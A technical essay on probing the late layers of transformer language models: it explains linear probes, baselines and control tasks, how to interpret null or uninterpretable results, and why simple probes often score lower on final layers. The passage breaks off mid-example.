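# Probing the late layers of transformers, and what null or uninterpretable results can establish

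## What does a probe measure, and what counts as a null result?

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal vectors to find out whether they can recover some property of the input from them. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024) gives the example of a probe trained on the vectors that a language model computes for the words "The cat meows for dinner" to output determiner, noun, verb, preposition, noun. If the probe labels new sentences well, the vectors carry information about parts of speech. Poor labeling is much harder to interpret, because the vectors may lack the information or the probe may have been the wrong tool for extracting it. This problem comes up often in the last layers of language models, where simple probes can score poorly or give scores that nobody can explain.

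### The transformer in outline

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up an embedding for each one. The embedding is a vector, a list of typically a few thousand numbers. A stack of layers then revises each vector.

Each layer has two modules. The attention module moves information between positions. For each token, it computes a set of weights and outputs a weighted sum built from the vectors at different positions. GPT-style models use only the current and earlier positions, while BERT, an early transformer from Google that many probing studies use, draws on both directions. The feed-forward module works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each entry, and multiplies the result by a second matrix.

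Neither module overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to it:

vector after the layer = vector before the layer + attention output + feed-forward output

*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the whole architecture this way and uses the common name for the running vector, the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the full sum, in which the stream at any layer equals the original embedding plus everything that the modules up to that point have added. After 20 layers, the stream is a single vector that sums the embedding and 40 module outputs.

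"Late layers" means roughly the last third of the stack, so layers 17 to 24 in a model with 24. After the last layer, the model normalises the vector and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which holds one set of weights for each token in the vocabulary. This gives one score per token, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) treats this last step as a linear readout. A linear probe has the same form, but its label is chosen by the researcher instead of always being the next token.

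### How to run a probe

Suppose the question is whether a model's vectors distinguish past-tense from present-tense sentences.

1. Freeze the model. Nothing in the later steps changes its weights.
2. Run the sentences through it and save one vector for each. This requires a choice of readout: which layer, which module inside it, which token position, and whether to average over tokens.
3. Attach the labels, say 1 for past and 0 for present.
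4. Fit the probe on one part of the data.
5. Score it on the part that it has never met.
6. Repeat with a fresh probe at every layer.

The usual probe is a logistic regression. For a vector h it computes

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

where w·h is a weighted sum of the vector's coordinates, b is a constant, and p is the probability that the label is 1. Training adjusts w and b so that p comes close to 1 for the past-tense sentences and close to 0 for the others. With more than two classes, softmax takes the place of this formula and each class gets its own weights. Step 5 is essential because the vectors are so long. A linear probe with 4,000 coordinates and 500 training sentences can usually fit any labelling of those sentences perfectly, including a random one.

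In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced linear probes on intermediate layers, using image classifiers, and compared the probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. They trained each probe on ResNet-50, a standard image model, to predict the image's class. Probe error on held-out images fell from 94% after the first block to 31% after the last, improving at almost every block between. The error fell this way because the probes predicted the same classes that the network had learned to output, and training had pushed its final layer to make those classes linearly separable. People who probe language models usually look for properties such as tense, sentiment, or truthfulness, and next-token training doesn't directly push the last layers to keep these linearly separable.

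A probe's score depends on the probe as well as on the model. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, compare probes to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, formalizes this by writing the score as a function of the probe, the probing dataset, the model, and the model's training data. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, argue that a claim that a model represents something linearly has no definite meaning until the researcher specifies the model, the location in it, the definition of the feature, and the evaluation data. So a probe measures how well one kind of classifier, given a certain amount of training data, predicts one set of labels from one readout, and any claim about the model is an inference from that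 measurement.

### Accuracy and AUC

Accuracy is the share of held-out examples that the probe labels correctly. AUC, short for area under the curve, is the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen positive example a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. AUC is 0.5 for a probe that scores examples at random and 1 for a perfect probe.

Take four held-out sentences. The two past-tense ones get scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and the two present-tense ones get 0.6 and 0.2. With a cut-off at 0.5, the probe labels 0.9 and 0.2 correctly and the other two wrongly, so accuracy is 2 out of 4, exactly chance. For the AUC, compare every past-tense score with every present-tense score:

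- 0.9 against 0.6: correct order
- 0.9 against 0.2: correct order
- 0.4 against 0.6: wrong order
- 0.4 against 0.2: correct order

Three pairs out of four are in the right order, so the AUC is 0.75. (A tie would count as half.) The two measures disagree because accuracy depends on the cut-off. At a cut-off of 0.3 accuracy would also be 75%, but a researcher who reported only the first accuracy would have reported a failure.

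Four examples are too few to show that the probe works. If the probe were useless, all six ways of placing two positives among four ranks would be equally likely. Two of the six give an AUC of 0.75 or more, so a useless probe would score that high one time in three.

### What a score has to beat

A probe's score alone cannot show whether it is high or low, as Belinkov illustrates with a hypothetical score of 87.8. Researchers have not always been careful about this. *Universal and Independent* (Serikov, Protasov and colleagues, 2022) cites one group that predicted sentence length from BERT with 69.5 to 96.2% accuracy and wrote that the information was somehow represented in the bottom layers. Another group got 38 to 51% from a recurrent network and called it "solid performance".

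The weakest baseline is chance, which is 50% accuracy for two equally common classes. If the classes are unequal, the baseline for accuracy is the majority class's share of the data. When 80% of the sentences are in the present tense, a probe that always answers "present" is 80% accurate, though its AUC is still 0.5. A stronger baseline is a probe on the input embeddings, before the first layer. A word's identity largely predicts its part of speech ("dinner" is nearly always a noun), so a claim about what the layers contribute has to be based on how far the score exceeds this baseline.

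Another comparison uses the same architecture with random weights, because untrained networks preserve enough of their input for probes to do surprisingly well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) trained part-of-speech probes on a model and on 100 randomly reinitialised copies of it. Only the middle layers of the trained model stood out from the copies.

Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks to address a different worry, that the probe learned the task by itself. They gave every word in the vocabulary one random label out of the same 45 that the real part-of-speech task uses. "Cat" might get the label for a past-tense verb, and it keeps that label in every sentence. Nothing about language helps with such a task, so the probe can only identify each word and memorise its label. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. On the first layer of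 ELMo, a recurrent language model that came before BERT, a linear probe reached 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of only 4.5, so we can infer very little about ELMo from its slightly higher accuracy.

The choice of comparison can reverse a conclusion about layers. These are the linear probe's results from Hewitt and Liang, with control accuracy worked out from the other two columns:

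| Representation | Part-of-speech accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network on ELMo's word embeddings | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

The second layer ranks first in selectivity, even though a probe on it is barely more accurate than one on an untrained network. Hewitt and Liang remark that, judging by accuracy, a reader might think the layer encodes nothing about parts of speech. They hypothesize that word identity is harder to extract from the second layer, so a probe that still reaches 96.6% accuracy there must rely on something else. This explanation fits the numbers.

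*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), which replaces accuracy with an information-theoretic measure, argues that control tasks are a poor stand-in for language because the best way to solve one is pure memorisation. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task always gives it the same label. Belinkov adds that control tasks suit properties of words, and that it is less clear how to build one for properties of whole sentences. Current studies tend to adapt control tasks to the shortcut they want to rule out. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) checked whether its probes might only detect how far along a chain of reasoning a vector came from, by shuffling the labels among vectors at the same position. The real probes beat the shuffled ones by an average of 0.284 AUC on one model and 0.263 on another.

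### Null, inconclusive and uninterpretable

Four different outcomes get described loosely as "the probe didn't work" or "the result is unclear".

The simplest null result is a probe that scores at chance. *Before the Choice* (2026) reports a preregistered test of whether a probe could recover the "unchosen state" of a decision from a language model's activations. The test used 293 pairs of examples from 200 families, enough to meet the sample criteria set beforehand, and the model had passed a check that it could do the task. The probe stayed near chance. The researchers listed two explanations that fitted the result equally well: the activations did not make the information accessible under those conditions, or the probe could not extract information that was there.

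A score can also be well above chance but no better than its control, like the second ELMo layer when the control is the untrained network. Both outcomes are null results, meaning probe scores that a researcher cannot tell apart from chance or from the control they had to beat. A null result of the second kind should always be reported with the name of the control, because the same 96.6% is null against one comparison and the best of the three against another.

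A null result is inconclusive when it is compatible both with no signal and with a signal large enough to matter. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (Hai and Li, 2026) opens with an auditor who gets an AUC of 0.55 when probing a model for gender information on a sample of a hundred sentences. Hai and Li give the standard deviation of a useless probe's AUC as the square root of (n₁ + n₂ + 1) / (12 n₁n₂), where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of positive and negative test examples. If the hundred sentences split evenly, that is √(101 / 30,000), or about 0.058. The auditor's score is therefore less than one standard deviation above 0.5. But the range within two standard deviations of the score, roughly 0.43 to 0.67, includes 0.65, and a true AUC that high would matter to anyone auditing for bias. Hai and Li say this result should be called "underpowered" rather than "unbiased".

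More data would narrow that range, but it would not help when the score changes with the analyst's choices. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, studied probes for whether a model registers that it is being tested. Researchers build these probes by contrasting activations on prompts that announce an evaluation with activations on ordinary prompts, and some have asked whether the probe's score rises with model size. Noël kept the four models, the task text and the scoring data fixed and varied only the wording of the ordinary prompts. The correlation between score and size was +0.94 with one wording, −0.02 with another and −0.82 with a third. Across several wordings of both kinds of prompt, differences between the models accounted for 0.8% of the variance in the score. When Noël also varied implementation details that published descriptions leave out, such as which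 layers to include, those details accounted for 27.5%. Four models are very few for a correlation, but each wording gave much the same slope on separate halves of the test items, so the differences between wordings are not just noise. This result is inconclusive about size, since reasonable choices can produce a strong trend in either direction or none.

The remaining outcome is an uninterpretable result, in which the score, often a high one, does not single out any explanation of what the model represents. In Hai and Li's example, the auditor also tests pairs such as "He is a doctor" and "She is a doctor", and the probe separates them perfectly, with an AUC of 1.0. The auditor wanted to know about stereotypes, but a model that only kept track of the pronoun would give the same score. Barez and colleagues list other causes, including a probe that picks up word frequency because frequency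 correlates with part of speech.

### Why failures get less scrutiny

Davies and Khakzar describe a strong assumption behind much probing work, that a model represents a property if and only if a probe can predict it. This assumption combines two inferences, that a probe's success shows the property is present and that its failure shows the property is absent. Most methodological criticism has addressed the first. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026), a review of 337 articles on syntax in transformers, summarises the standard argument only in its positive form, that if a classifier recovers parts of speech from a layer, the layer encodes them. The review also reports that probing studies of BERT-like models fell from 27 in 2022 to 11 in 2023, after Belinkov's critique, and suggests that growing awareness of the method's limits may explain the decline.

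Early papers made the second inference, from low accuracy to absence, with little argument. Belinkov quotes a 2018 paper by Dieuwke Hupkes, Sara Veldhoen and Willem Zuidema as saying that "low accuracy suggests this information is not represented in the hidden state". Yossi Adi and colleagues had written much the same in 2017, though they hedged that the property might only be "not encoded in a useful way". The survey by Barez and colleagues now lists this inference among the inappropriate uses of probing. Yet its six recommended standards are mostly about not overreading a success, and none specifies when a low score counts as evidence. Hai and Li point out that control tasks help to judge whether a positive finding is trustworthy, but that the field has lacked a matching analysis for nulls.

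Control tasks cannot establish that a representation lacks the property being probed. When Hewitt and Liang probed ELMo's first layer for the grammatical links between words, a probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the control, giving a selectivity (real accuracy minus control accuracy) of −0.7. A simpler probe on the same vectors had a selectivity of 6.6. The negative selectivity arose because the first probe was so good at memorising the control task, so it isn't evidence that ELMo lacks syntax.

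The usual safeguards, such as restricting the probe to a weighted sum, subtracting a control score and requiring a margin, make false successes rarer but, on the same data, make missed signals more common. In *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026), a probe counts as successful only if it is significantly better than probes trained on shuffled labels and at least 5% better on average, a threshold the researchers chose as a conservative guard against false positives. Under that rule, a real advantage of 4% counts as a failure even if it is perfectly repeatable.

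## Do simple probes do worse on late layers?

Simple probes usually score lower on a language model's last layer than on its best one. In the two largest recent comparisons, the average difference was one to three percentage points, which is smaller than the effect of some other readout choices. The drop is clearest at the very last layer. In many models, the best layer is slightly earlier but still in the last third of the layers.

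### How large the drop is

In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) turned texts into vectors with every layer of several language models, then tested each layer's vectors on 32 tasks from a standard benchmark. The models included GPT-style transformers such as Pythia and Llama 3, as well as BERT and Mamba, which isn't a transformer. In every architecture, some intermediate layer beat the last one, and the best layer was often near the middle. The average advantage ranged from 2% to 16%. *Does Representation Matter?* (2024), which also used 32 tasks from this benchmark, had found an advantage of at least 2% in each of three architectures.

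The 16% combines results from probes with results from clustering and reranking tasks, where the benchmark trains no classifier and compares vectors directly by distance or similarity. A linear probe can learn to ignore a large, useless coordinate, which would still affect the distance between vectors. So a layer might do badly at clustering and still be fine for a probe.

Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, used only linear probes. They ran more than 144,000 probe evaluations, about 54,000 of them on language models and the rest on image models. They tested nine language models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 1 to 12 billion parameters, on 24 text classification tasks in 31 languages. They averaged each text's token vectors and fitted a logistic regression to the averages, with only 8 to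 16 training examples per class. They did this at eight places inside every layer, including the residual stream and the normalised feed-forward input, the rescaled copy of the stream that the feed-forward module receives.

| What the probe reads | Average gain over the last layer's residual stream, in points |
|---|---|
| Residual stream at 60% depth | 0.5 |
| Residual stream at each model's best layer | about 1.1 |
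| Normalised feed-forward input at 60% depth | 2.4 |
| Each model's best combination of layer and module | 2.9 |

One fixed choice at 60% depth recovers 86% of the gain from searching every layer and module, but that choice (the third row of the table) changes the module as well as the depth. Moving from the last layer to 60% depth within the residual stream, which interpretability work usually studies, improves results by only half a point on average. The change ranged from a loss of 1.1 points on the smallest Llama model to a gain of 1.3 on the largest.

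Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Between the Layers*, tested 25 smaller models, with 66 to 581 million parameters, on 13 datasets. Their main comparison of best and last layers used 12 encoders (models like BERT). Across 383 combinations of model, dataset, token readout and probe, the best layer beat the last by 3.0 points on average. The last layer was the best in 23.5% of the combinations. If depth made no difference, each layer of a 12-layer model would be best about 8% of the time, so the last layer is best more often than chance would predict.

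The average combines very different gaps for different kinds of model. Calculated from Batra and colleagues' figures for each family, the gap is 1.6 points for GPT-style models, which they tested only on multiple-choice questions, and 12.4 for encoder-decoders such as T5, which have one stack of layers for reading text and another for writing it. By task, it ranges from 1.2 points on multiple-choice questions to 11.1 on judging how similar two sentences are (scored as a rank correlation multiplied by 100). Any single figure for the late-layer drop therefore depends heavily on which models and tasks are included.

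### The last layer and the last third

Most of these comparisons are between the best layer and the final one, so they give little evidence about the other late layers. Batra and colleagues also recorded where the best layer fell in 617 runs across all 25 models. It was in the first third of the stack in 183 runs, the middle third in 140, and the last third in 294, or nearly half.

In the nine larger GPT-style models that Odonnat and colleagues tested, the best depth for probing the normalised feed-forward input was between 50% and 70% of the way through the model. "Middle layers are best" is therefore a fair summary for models of this kind, at least when the probe averages over tokens, but a poor one for small encoders, where a probe that fails on layer 12 may do very well on layer 10.

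### The choice of token

In the runs of Batra and colleagues, which layer was best depended strongly on which token vectors the probe received. They used four options: mean pooling, which averages over all tokens; the CLS token, a special token that BERT-like models place at the start of the input and that researchers often use as a summary of it; the last token; and a combination for pairs of sentences.

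| Tokens that the probe reads | Best layer in first third | Middle third | Last third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean over all tokens | 61.1% | 9.7% | 29.2% |
| CLS token | 11.1% | 22.1% | 66.8% |
| Last token | 33.3% | 28.0% | 38.7% |
| Sentence-pair combination | 22.8% | 38.0% | 39.2% |

These percentages aren't directly comparable, because the mean-pooling runs were all classification tasks while the CLS runs covered four types of task. But the difference remains when the task type is the same. Batra and colleagues took classification runs matched by model, dataset and probe, and found the earliest layer in each run that came within one point of the best layer. It was in the first third of the layers for 83.2% of the mean-pooling runs and 20.6% of the CLS runs.

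The architecture explains much of this. Before the first layer, the CLS token has the same embedding in every input, so a probe on it can only score at chance. Attention then takes some layers to bring information about the sentence to that position. Mean pooling has access to the words from the start, and a word like "terrible" is already good evidence that a review is negative. A low score on the CLS token in layer 2 is therefore very weak evidence about what the other tokens in layer 2 contain.

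Choosing the right tokens can also matter more than choosing the right layer. In 107 matched classification comparisons, with each readout at its own best layer, mean pooling beat the CLS token by 8.3 points on average, compared with a 3.0-point gap between the best and last layers. On sentence similarity, the CLS token beat the last token in about three quarters of comparisons, so no single readout is right for every task.

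Batra and colleagues report 24 runs with a CLS readout on GPT-style models, which have no CLS token in BERT's sense. In every run, some layer in the first third scored within a point of the best. If CLS here means the first position, the probe would have had almost nothing to read at any depth, because tokens in these models attend only to themselves and earlier tokens, so the first token never receives information about the rest of the text. The probe's scores would then be about the same at every layer, and an early layer would score close to the best.

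### Which properties fade

In Odonnat and colleagues' results, averaged over the nine models, the residual stream at 60% depth did better than the last layer on 15 of the 24 tasks and worse on the other nine. The eight tasks about sentiment or emotional tone all improved, by 3.8 points on average, and one Polish task gained 8.9. The other sixteen, which include news topics, legal texts and sarcasm, got worse by 1.1 points on average, and a set of Italian legal cases lost 5.4. Odonnat and colleagues do not group the tasks this way, and a grouping made after seeing the results needs checking on new tasks. Still, the small average gain of 0.5 points clearly combines large gains and large losses.

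Whether a probe does better on the last layer or an earlier one can also depend on the model, even for the same task. On DBpedia, where the task is to sort encyclopedia entries by category, moving the probe from the last layer to 60% depth lowered accuracy from 91.3% to 82.4% in the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model but raised it from 91.1% to 93.1% in the 3-billion-parameter Llama model.

Across six languages and models from BERT to the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, linear probes can read a word's inflection, such as whether a noun is singular or plural, at every depth. Lexical identity, meaning which dictionary word a form belongs to, is easy to read in early layers but becomes harder to read in deeper ones. A probe that distinguishes "walk" from "run" is therefore much more likely to fail on a late layer than one that distinguishes past from present tense. The lower control-task accuracy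 on ELMo's second layer fits this pattern.

### Whether BERT's layers follow a pipeline

If each kind of linguistic information had its own place in the stack, researchers could predict where a given probe should succeed. Older language-processing software worked in a fixed order: it labelled parts of speech, parsed the sentence, picked out names, worked out who did what to whom, and then decided which expressions referred to the same thing. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, reported that BERT represents these steps in identifiable regions of its stack and in the same order. On this account, it would be unsurprising for a part-of-speech probe to do worse on late layers, since those layers represent later steps.

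In *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, Niu, Lu and Penn (2022) disputed the emphasis on depth. Their probe, GridLoc, also takes into account token positions, rounds of training and random seeds. With it they found regularities stronger than the ordering by layer, and concluded that "pseudo-cognitive appeals to layer depth" may not be the best way to explain BERT.

The later results on readouts support their caution. The best layer for one model and one dataset can move from late to early when the probe averages over tokens, so the position of the peak can't be a property of the model alone. But Batra and colleagues tested whole sentences and pairs of sentences, whereas most steps in the classical pipeline concern words and phrases. The ordering could still hold for those steps under one fixed readout. Even so, it is too uncertain to justify reporting that a model lacks a property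 because a probe found nothing at the one layer where the pipeline predicts it.

### Where the last layers do well

Some models, such as contrastive sentence encoders, are trained in a way that should make their last layer good for probing. Their training pulls together the vectors of sentences with similar meanings and pushes other vectors apart, so the final output is supposed to be a useful summary of the sentence. Batra and colleagues found that the best layer in their sentence-transformer group had a median depth of 92%, and at least a quarter of the runs peaked at the last layer. The best layer still depended on the readout, though. With mean pooling, the best layer of contrastive encoder-decoder models was in the first third in 11 of 12 classification runs.

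The most direct evidence on the effect of training comes from Odonnat and colleagues, who took a vision transformer trained on a large, general image collection and probed it on several other datasets. The last layer did well on images close to the original training data, while intermediate layers did better on heavily distorted ones. After they trained the whole model further on each dataset, probe accuracy rose steadily towards the last layers. The images and architecture stayed the same, so the late-layer drop can't be an unavoidable effect of depth. It disappeared once the model had been trained to predict the probe's labels, as the ResNet-50 that Alain and Bengio probed had been.

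The same experiments show that a probe can do badly on the last layer's residual stream even when a probe elsewhere in that layer does better. Across 15 image models and 18 datasets, the best place to probe was most often inside the final layer's feed-forward module, just after the nonlinear function. Probes there beat probes on the final residual stream in 63.7% of cases.

### The bias from picking the best layer

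Several of the gaps above are biased upward because the same test scores were used both to choose the best layer and to measure its performance. Every test score includes some random error, and the highest score is likely to be too high.

Take a model with 32 layers and suppose that depth makes no difference at all, so a probe's true accuracy is 70% on every layer. With 1,000 test items, the standard error of each score is

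√(0.7 × 0.3 / 1,000) = 0.0145, or 1.45 points.

The largest of 32 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.07 standard deviations above the mean. If the errors on different layers were independent, the best layer would therefore be expected to score

70 + 2.07 × 1.45 = 73.0%.

The last layer's expected score would still be 70%. The researcher would report that some earlier layer is three points better, although all 32 are equally good.

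Real layers don't make independent errors. The probes all face the same test items, and neighbouring layers have very similar vectors, since each layer only adds to the stream. An ambiguous sentence that defeats the probe on layer 20 will probably defeat it on layer 21 as well. Let ρ be the correlation between the errors in any two layers' scores. Each error then has a part that all the layers share and a part of its own, and the second part has a standard deviation of 1.45 × √(1 − ρ). The shared part moves every score up or down together and can't help one layer to win. The expected inflation is then

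3.0 × √(1 − ρ) points.

A researcher can estimate ρ by counting the items that the probe gets right on exactly one of two layers. Two independent probes with 70% accuracy would differ in this way on 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 × 1,000 = 420 items. If the two layers differ on only 60, then 1 − ρ is 60/420, and the inflation falls to 3.0 × √(1/7), about 1.1 points. This calculation treats all pairs of layers alike, although distant layers will usually differ on more items than neighbours. It also assumes that all layers have the same true accuracy. If some are much worse than others, they have almost no chance of getting the highest measured accuracy, and the inflation is even smaller.

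The bias affects counts as well as averages. In a 32-layer model where depth made no difference, some other layer would beat the last by luck in 31 tasks out of 32. So when Skean and colleagues report that some intermediate layer beats the final one "in nearly every task", that count by itself is very weak evidence of a drop. The size of the gaps is better evidence, because luck on one test set is very unlikely to produce an average advantage of 16%.

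Odonnat and colleagues call their best-layer figures "oracle" gains and state that computing them requires access to the test scores. Their fixed choice of 60% depth is much less affected by selection, since it applies one rule to nine models instead of picking the best layer for each. Some selection remains, because they chose both the module and the depth after seeing results from the same models and tasks. But they chose 60% for the normalised feed-forward input, so selection contributes less to the half-point gain for the residual stream at that depth.

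Batra and colleagues also tested a selector that chooses layers without using any labels. It scores each layer by the shape of its cloud of vectors, for example by how many directions the vectors spread in, and adds a mild preference for layers at about 80% depth. Over the same 383 encoder combinations, the layers it picked beat the last layer by 1.20 points, with a 95% interval from 0.85 to 1.54. The selector often misses the best layer, so 1.20 probably understates the best layer's advantage, just as 3.0 probably overstates it. The interval is likely too narrow, because the combinations reuse the same 12 models and eight datasets and so are not independent. They also compared several versions of the selector on these combinations, which may have slightly inflated the gain. Even so, the gain is good evidence that the last-layer drop in encoders is real.

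The usual remedy is to split the labelled data into three parts: one to train the probes, one to choose the layer, and one to score that layer once. A researcher can also choose the layer before looking at any results.

Picking the best layer also matters for null results, because it raises the expected score of a useless probe. In the bias audit with a hundred test sentences, the standard deviation of a useless probe's AUC was 0.058. If the auditor tried 32 layers and reported the best, the expected AUC of a useless probe would be 0.5 + 2.07 × 0.058, or 0.62, if errors were independent across layers, and about 0.55 with the correlation from the example above. A shuffled-label control therefore has to repeat the whole search, taking the best of the 32 layers after each shuffle. If the best layer's AUC were compared with 0.5 instead, many null results would look like discoveries.

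## What happens in late layers that can defeat a simple probe?

At least five things that happen in a transformer's late layers can lower a simple probe's score, and most of them can do so without removing any information. Several can happen in the same layer, so researchers can't identify the cause from the drop alone. But each affects the vectors differently, and researchers can test for these effects.

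### The vector turns towards the next token

When a GPT-style model processes "The cat meows for dinner", its vector for "cat" starts out as the embedding of "cat". After the last layer, the unembedding matrix has to turn that vector into a high score for the next word, "meows". This last step doesn't require the vector to still encode "cat".

In *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019) trained one architecture on the same data for three tasks: predicting the next word, filling in hidden words as BERT does, and translating. They estimated how much information each layer's vectors carried about the token at the same position. To make this feasible, they grouped 5 million vectors into 10,000 clusters and replaced each vector with its cluster. In the next-word model, information about the current token fell with depth while information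 about the next token rose. In the hidden-word model, information about the current token fell and then recovered in the top two layers, which prepare to output that same token.

Clustering groups vectors by distance, so it keeps only the large differences between them and may lose a small one that a linear probe could use. The result therefore shows that the current token stops dominating the vector, but not that the vector has lost the token's identity.

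Two later studies found more complicated curves. *Rethinking the Understanding Ability across LLMs through Mutual Information* (2025) measured how recoverable tokens are in OPT, a GPT-style model, and in RoBERTa-large, a successor to BERT. In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026), Rizwan, Haider and colleagues trained linear probes to identify the current token at every layer of several models, including Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3.

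| Model | Trained to predict | How recoverable the current token is, from first layer to last |
|---|---|---|
| Next-word model of Voita and colleagues | Next token | Falls throughout |
| Hidden-word model of Voita and colleagues | Hidden tokens | Falls, then recovers in the top two layers |
| RoBERTa-large | Hidden tokens | Falls gradually |
| OPT | Next token | Rises, peaks in the middle, then falls |
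| Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 | Next token | Starts high, dips in the middle, partly recovers, then falls again |

Results for the next-token models differ in the middle layers, perhaps partly because the studies measured different things, but in all of these models the current token becomes harder to recover near the output. In RoBERTa-large, the token doesn't become easier to recover again in the top layers, so the pattern in the hidden-word model isn't general.

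Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, looked for the components behind this change in GPT-2, Pythia and Phi models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. They propose four overlapping stages. Early layers combine tokens into words and names, the next layers build features of the text, later layers turn those features into predictions, and the last few sharpen the predictions.

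Lad and colleagues' evidence for the last two stages comes from neurons, the individual entries of the vector in the middle of a feed-forward module. Each neuron adds its own fixed vector to the residual stream, in proportion to its activation. Multiplying that vector by the unembedding matrix gives the neuron's direct effect on every token's score. "Prediction neurons" strongly raise the scores of a few tokens, and "suppression neurons" strongly lower the scores of a few. Prediction neurons appear around the model's midpoint and are most common at about 85% depth. Suppression neurons outnumber them in the last few layers. Lad and colleagues suggest that suppression neurons may, among other things, delete features that the model no longer needs, but they didn't test this directly.

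A shift towards predicting the next token should hurt probes for properties of the current word and help probes for properties of the next one. It should do less harm to probes for properties that affect both words. This may be why inflection stays readable at every depth while lexical identity becomes harder to read. Whether a noun is plural affects the verb that follows, often regardless of which noun it is.

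A researcher can test whether the vectors shift from encoding the current token to encoding the next one by training two probes on the same vectors at each layer, one for the current token's part of speech and one for the next token's. Because the two labels are correlated ("the" usually comes before a noun or an adjective), the test set should include many cases where one label doesn't predict the other well. If the first probe's score falls with depth while the second's rises, the vectors are shifting toward the next token.

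Researchers can also test for deletion, because each module adds its output to the residual stream. Suppose a tense probe works after layer 16 of 24, and past-tense sentences average +2 along the probe's direction while present-tense ones average −2. The researcher can project the outputs of the 16 attention and MLP modules in layers 17–24 onto that direction and add them up. If the total averages −1.8 for past-tense sentences and +1.8 for present-tense ones, the gap shrinks from 4 to 0.4, and the late layers have mostly cancelled the signal. If the total is about the same for both groups, the gap is intact and a failure at layer 24 needs another explanation.

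### Training only makes some properties linear at the end

The last step of a transformer is linear, which might suggest that its last layer is the best place for a linear probe. If h is the final normalised vector, and u_a and u_b are the unembedding weights for tokens a and b, then

log(p(a) / p(b)) = h·(u_a − u_b)

The model can make "are" more likely than "is" only by moving h along one fixed direction. So a property that consistently changes those odds, such as whether the subject is plural, has to shift h along that direction.

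Researchers have turned this into theorems, but Lee and colleagues point out that the proofs define the model's output by this same formula, so they apply only to the vector just before the unembedding. Earlier vectors pass through the nonlinear functions of later layers before they affect the output. John Hewitt makes the same point in *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*. Adding a vector v at layer 10 doesn't simply add v to layer 20, because every module in between receives a different input and produces a different output.

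The formula also leaves out properties that don't affect the next token. For example, "The film was dull. The capital of France is" and "The film was superb. The capital of France is" both continue with "Paris", so training doesn't push the final vector at "is" to separate the good review from the bad one.

Voita and colleagues note that in earlier layers, a vector must also preserve information that other positions need. This is no longer necessary after the last layer's attention module, because the layer's output goes only to the unembedding. That may be one reason why the drop is clearest at the very last layer.

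Lee and colleagues leave open why experiments usually find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers when the theorems concern the last layer. This may be partly because the theorems concern properties that change the next token's odds, while researchers often probe for properties that don't. To test this, a researcher can give each text two endings, one where the property matters to the next word ("Overall, the film was") and one where it doesn't ("The capital of France is"). If the late-layer probe fails only with the second ending, it probably fails because the final prediction doesn't need the property.

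### A few coordinates become very large

*How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) measured the average cosine similarity between the vectors of randomly chosen words. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If the vectors pointed evenly in all directions, the average would be about 0. In GPT-2 it was roughly 0.6 from layer 2 to layer 8, then rose steeply until any two words had almost perfect similarity in the last layer. This unevenness is called anisotropy.

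Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, traced most of the high cosine similarity between unrelated words to between one and five of 768 coordinates. In the last layer of XLNet, an early transformer, one coordinate averaged 180, while the others averaged −0.084 with a standard deviation of 0.77. If that coordinate were exactly 180 for every word, its square would be 32,400, and the squares of the other 767 would add up to about 460. Two words would then have a cosine similarity of about 32,400 / 32,860, or 0.99, even if their other coordinates were uncorrelated.

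Timkey and van Schijndel standardised the vectors by subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Cosine similarities in the later layers then matched human judgments of word similarity at least as well as those in the middle layers. Before standardisation, cosine similarity had made late layers look bad at representing meaning. Subtracting the mean alone wasn't enough in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the large coordinates also varied a great deal from word to word.

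These results concern similarity, and a linear probe can give a useless coordinate a weight of zero. Whether it does so depends on regularisation, the penalty on large weights that most probes use to avoid overfitting. Take vectors with only two coordinates:

- The first is noise, normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 100.
- The second is +0.1 for past-tense sentences and −0.1 for present-tense ones.

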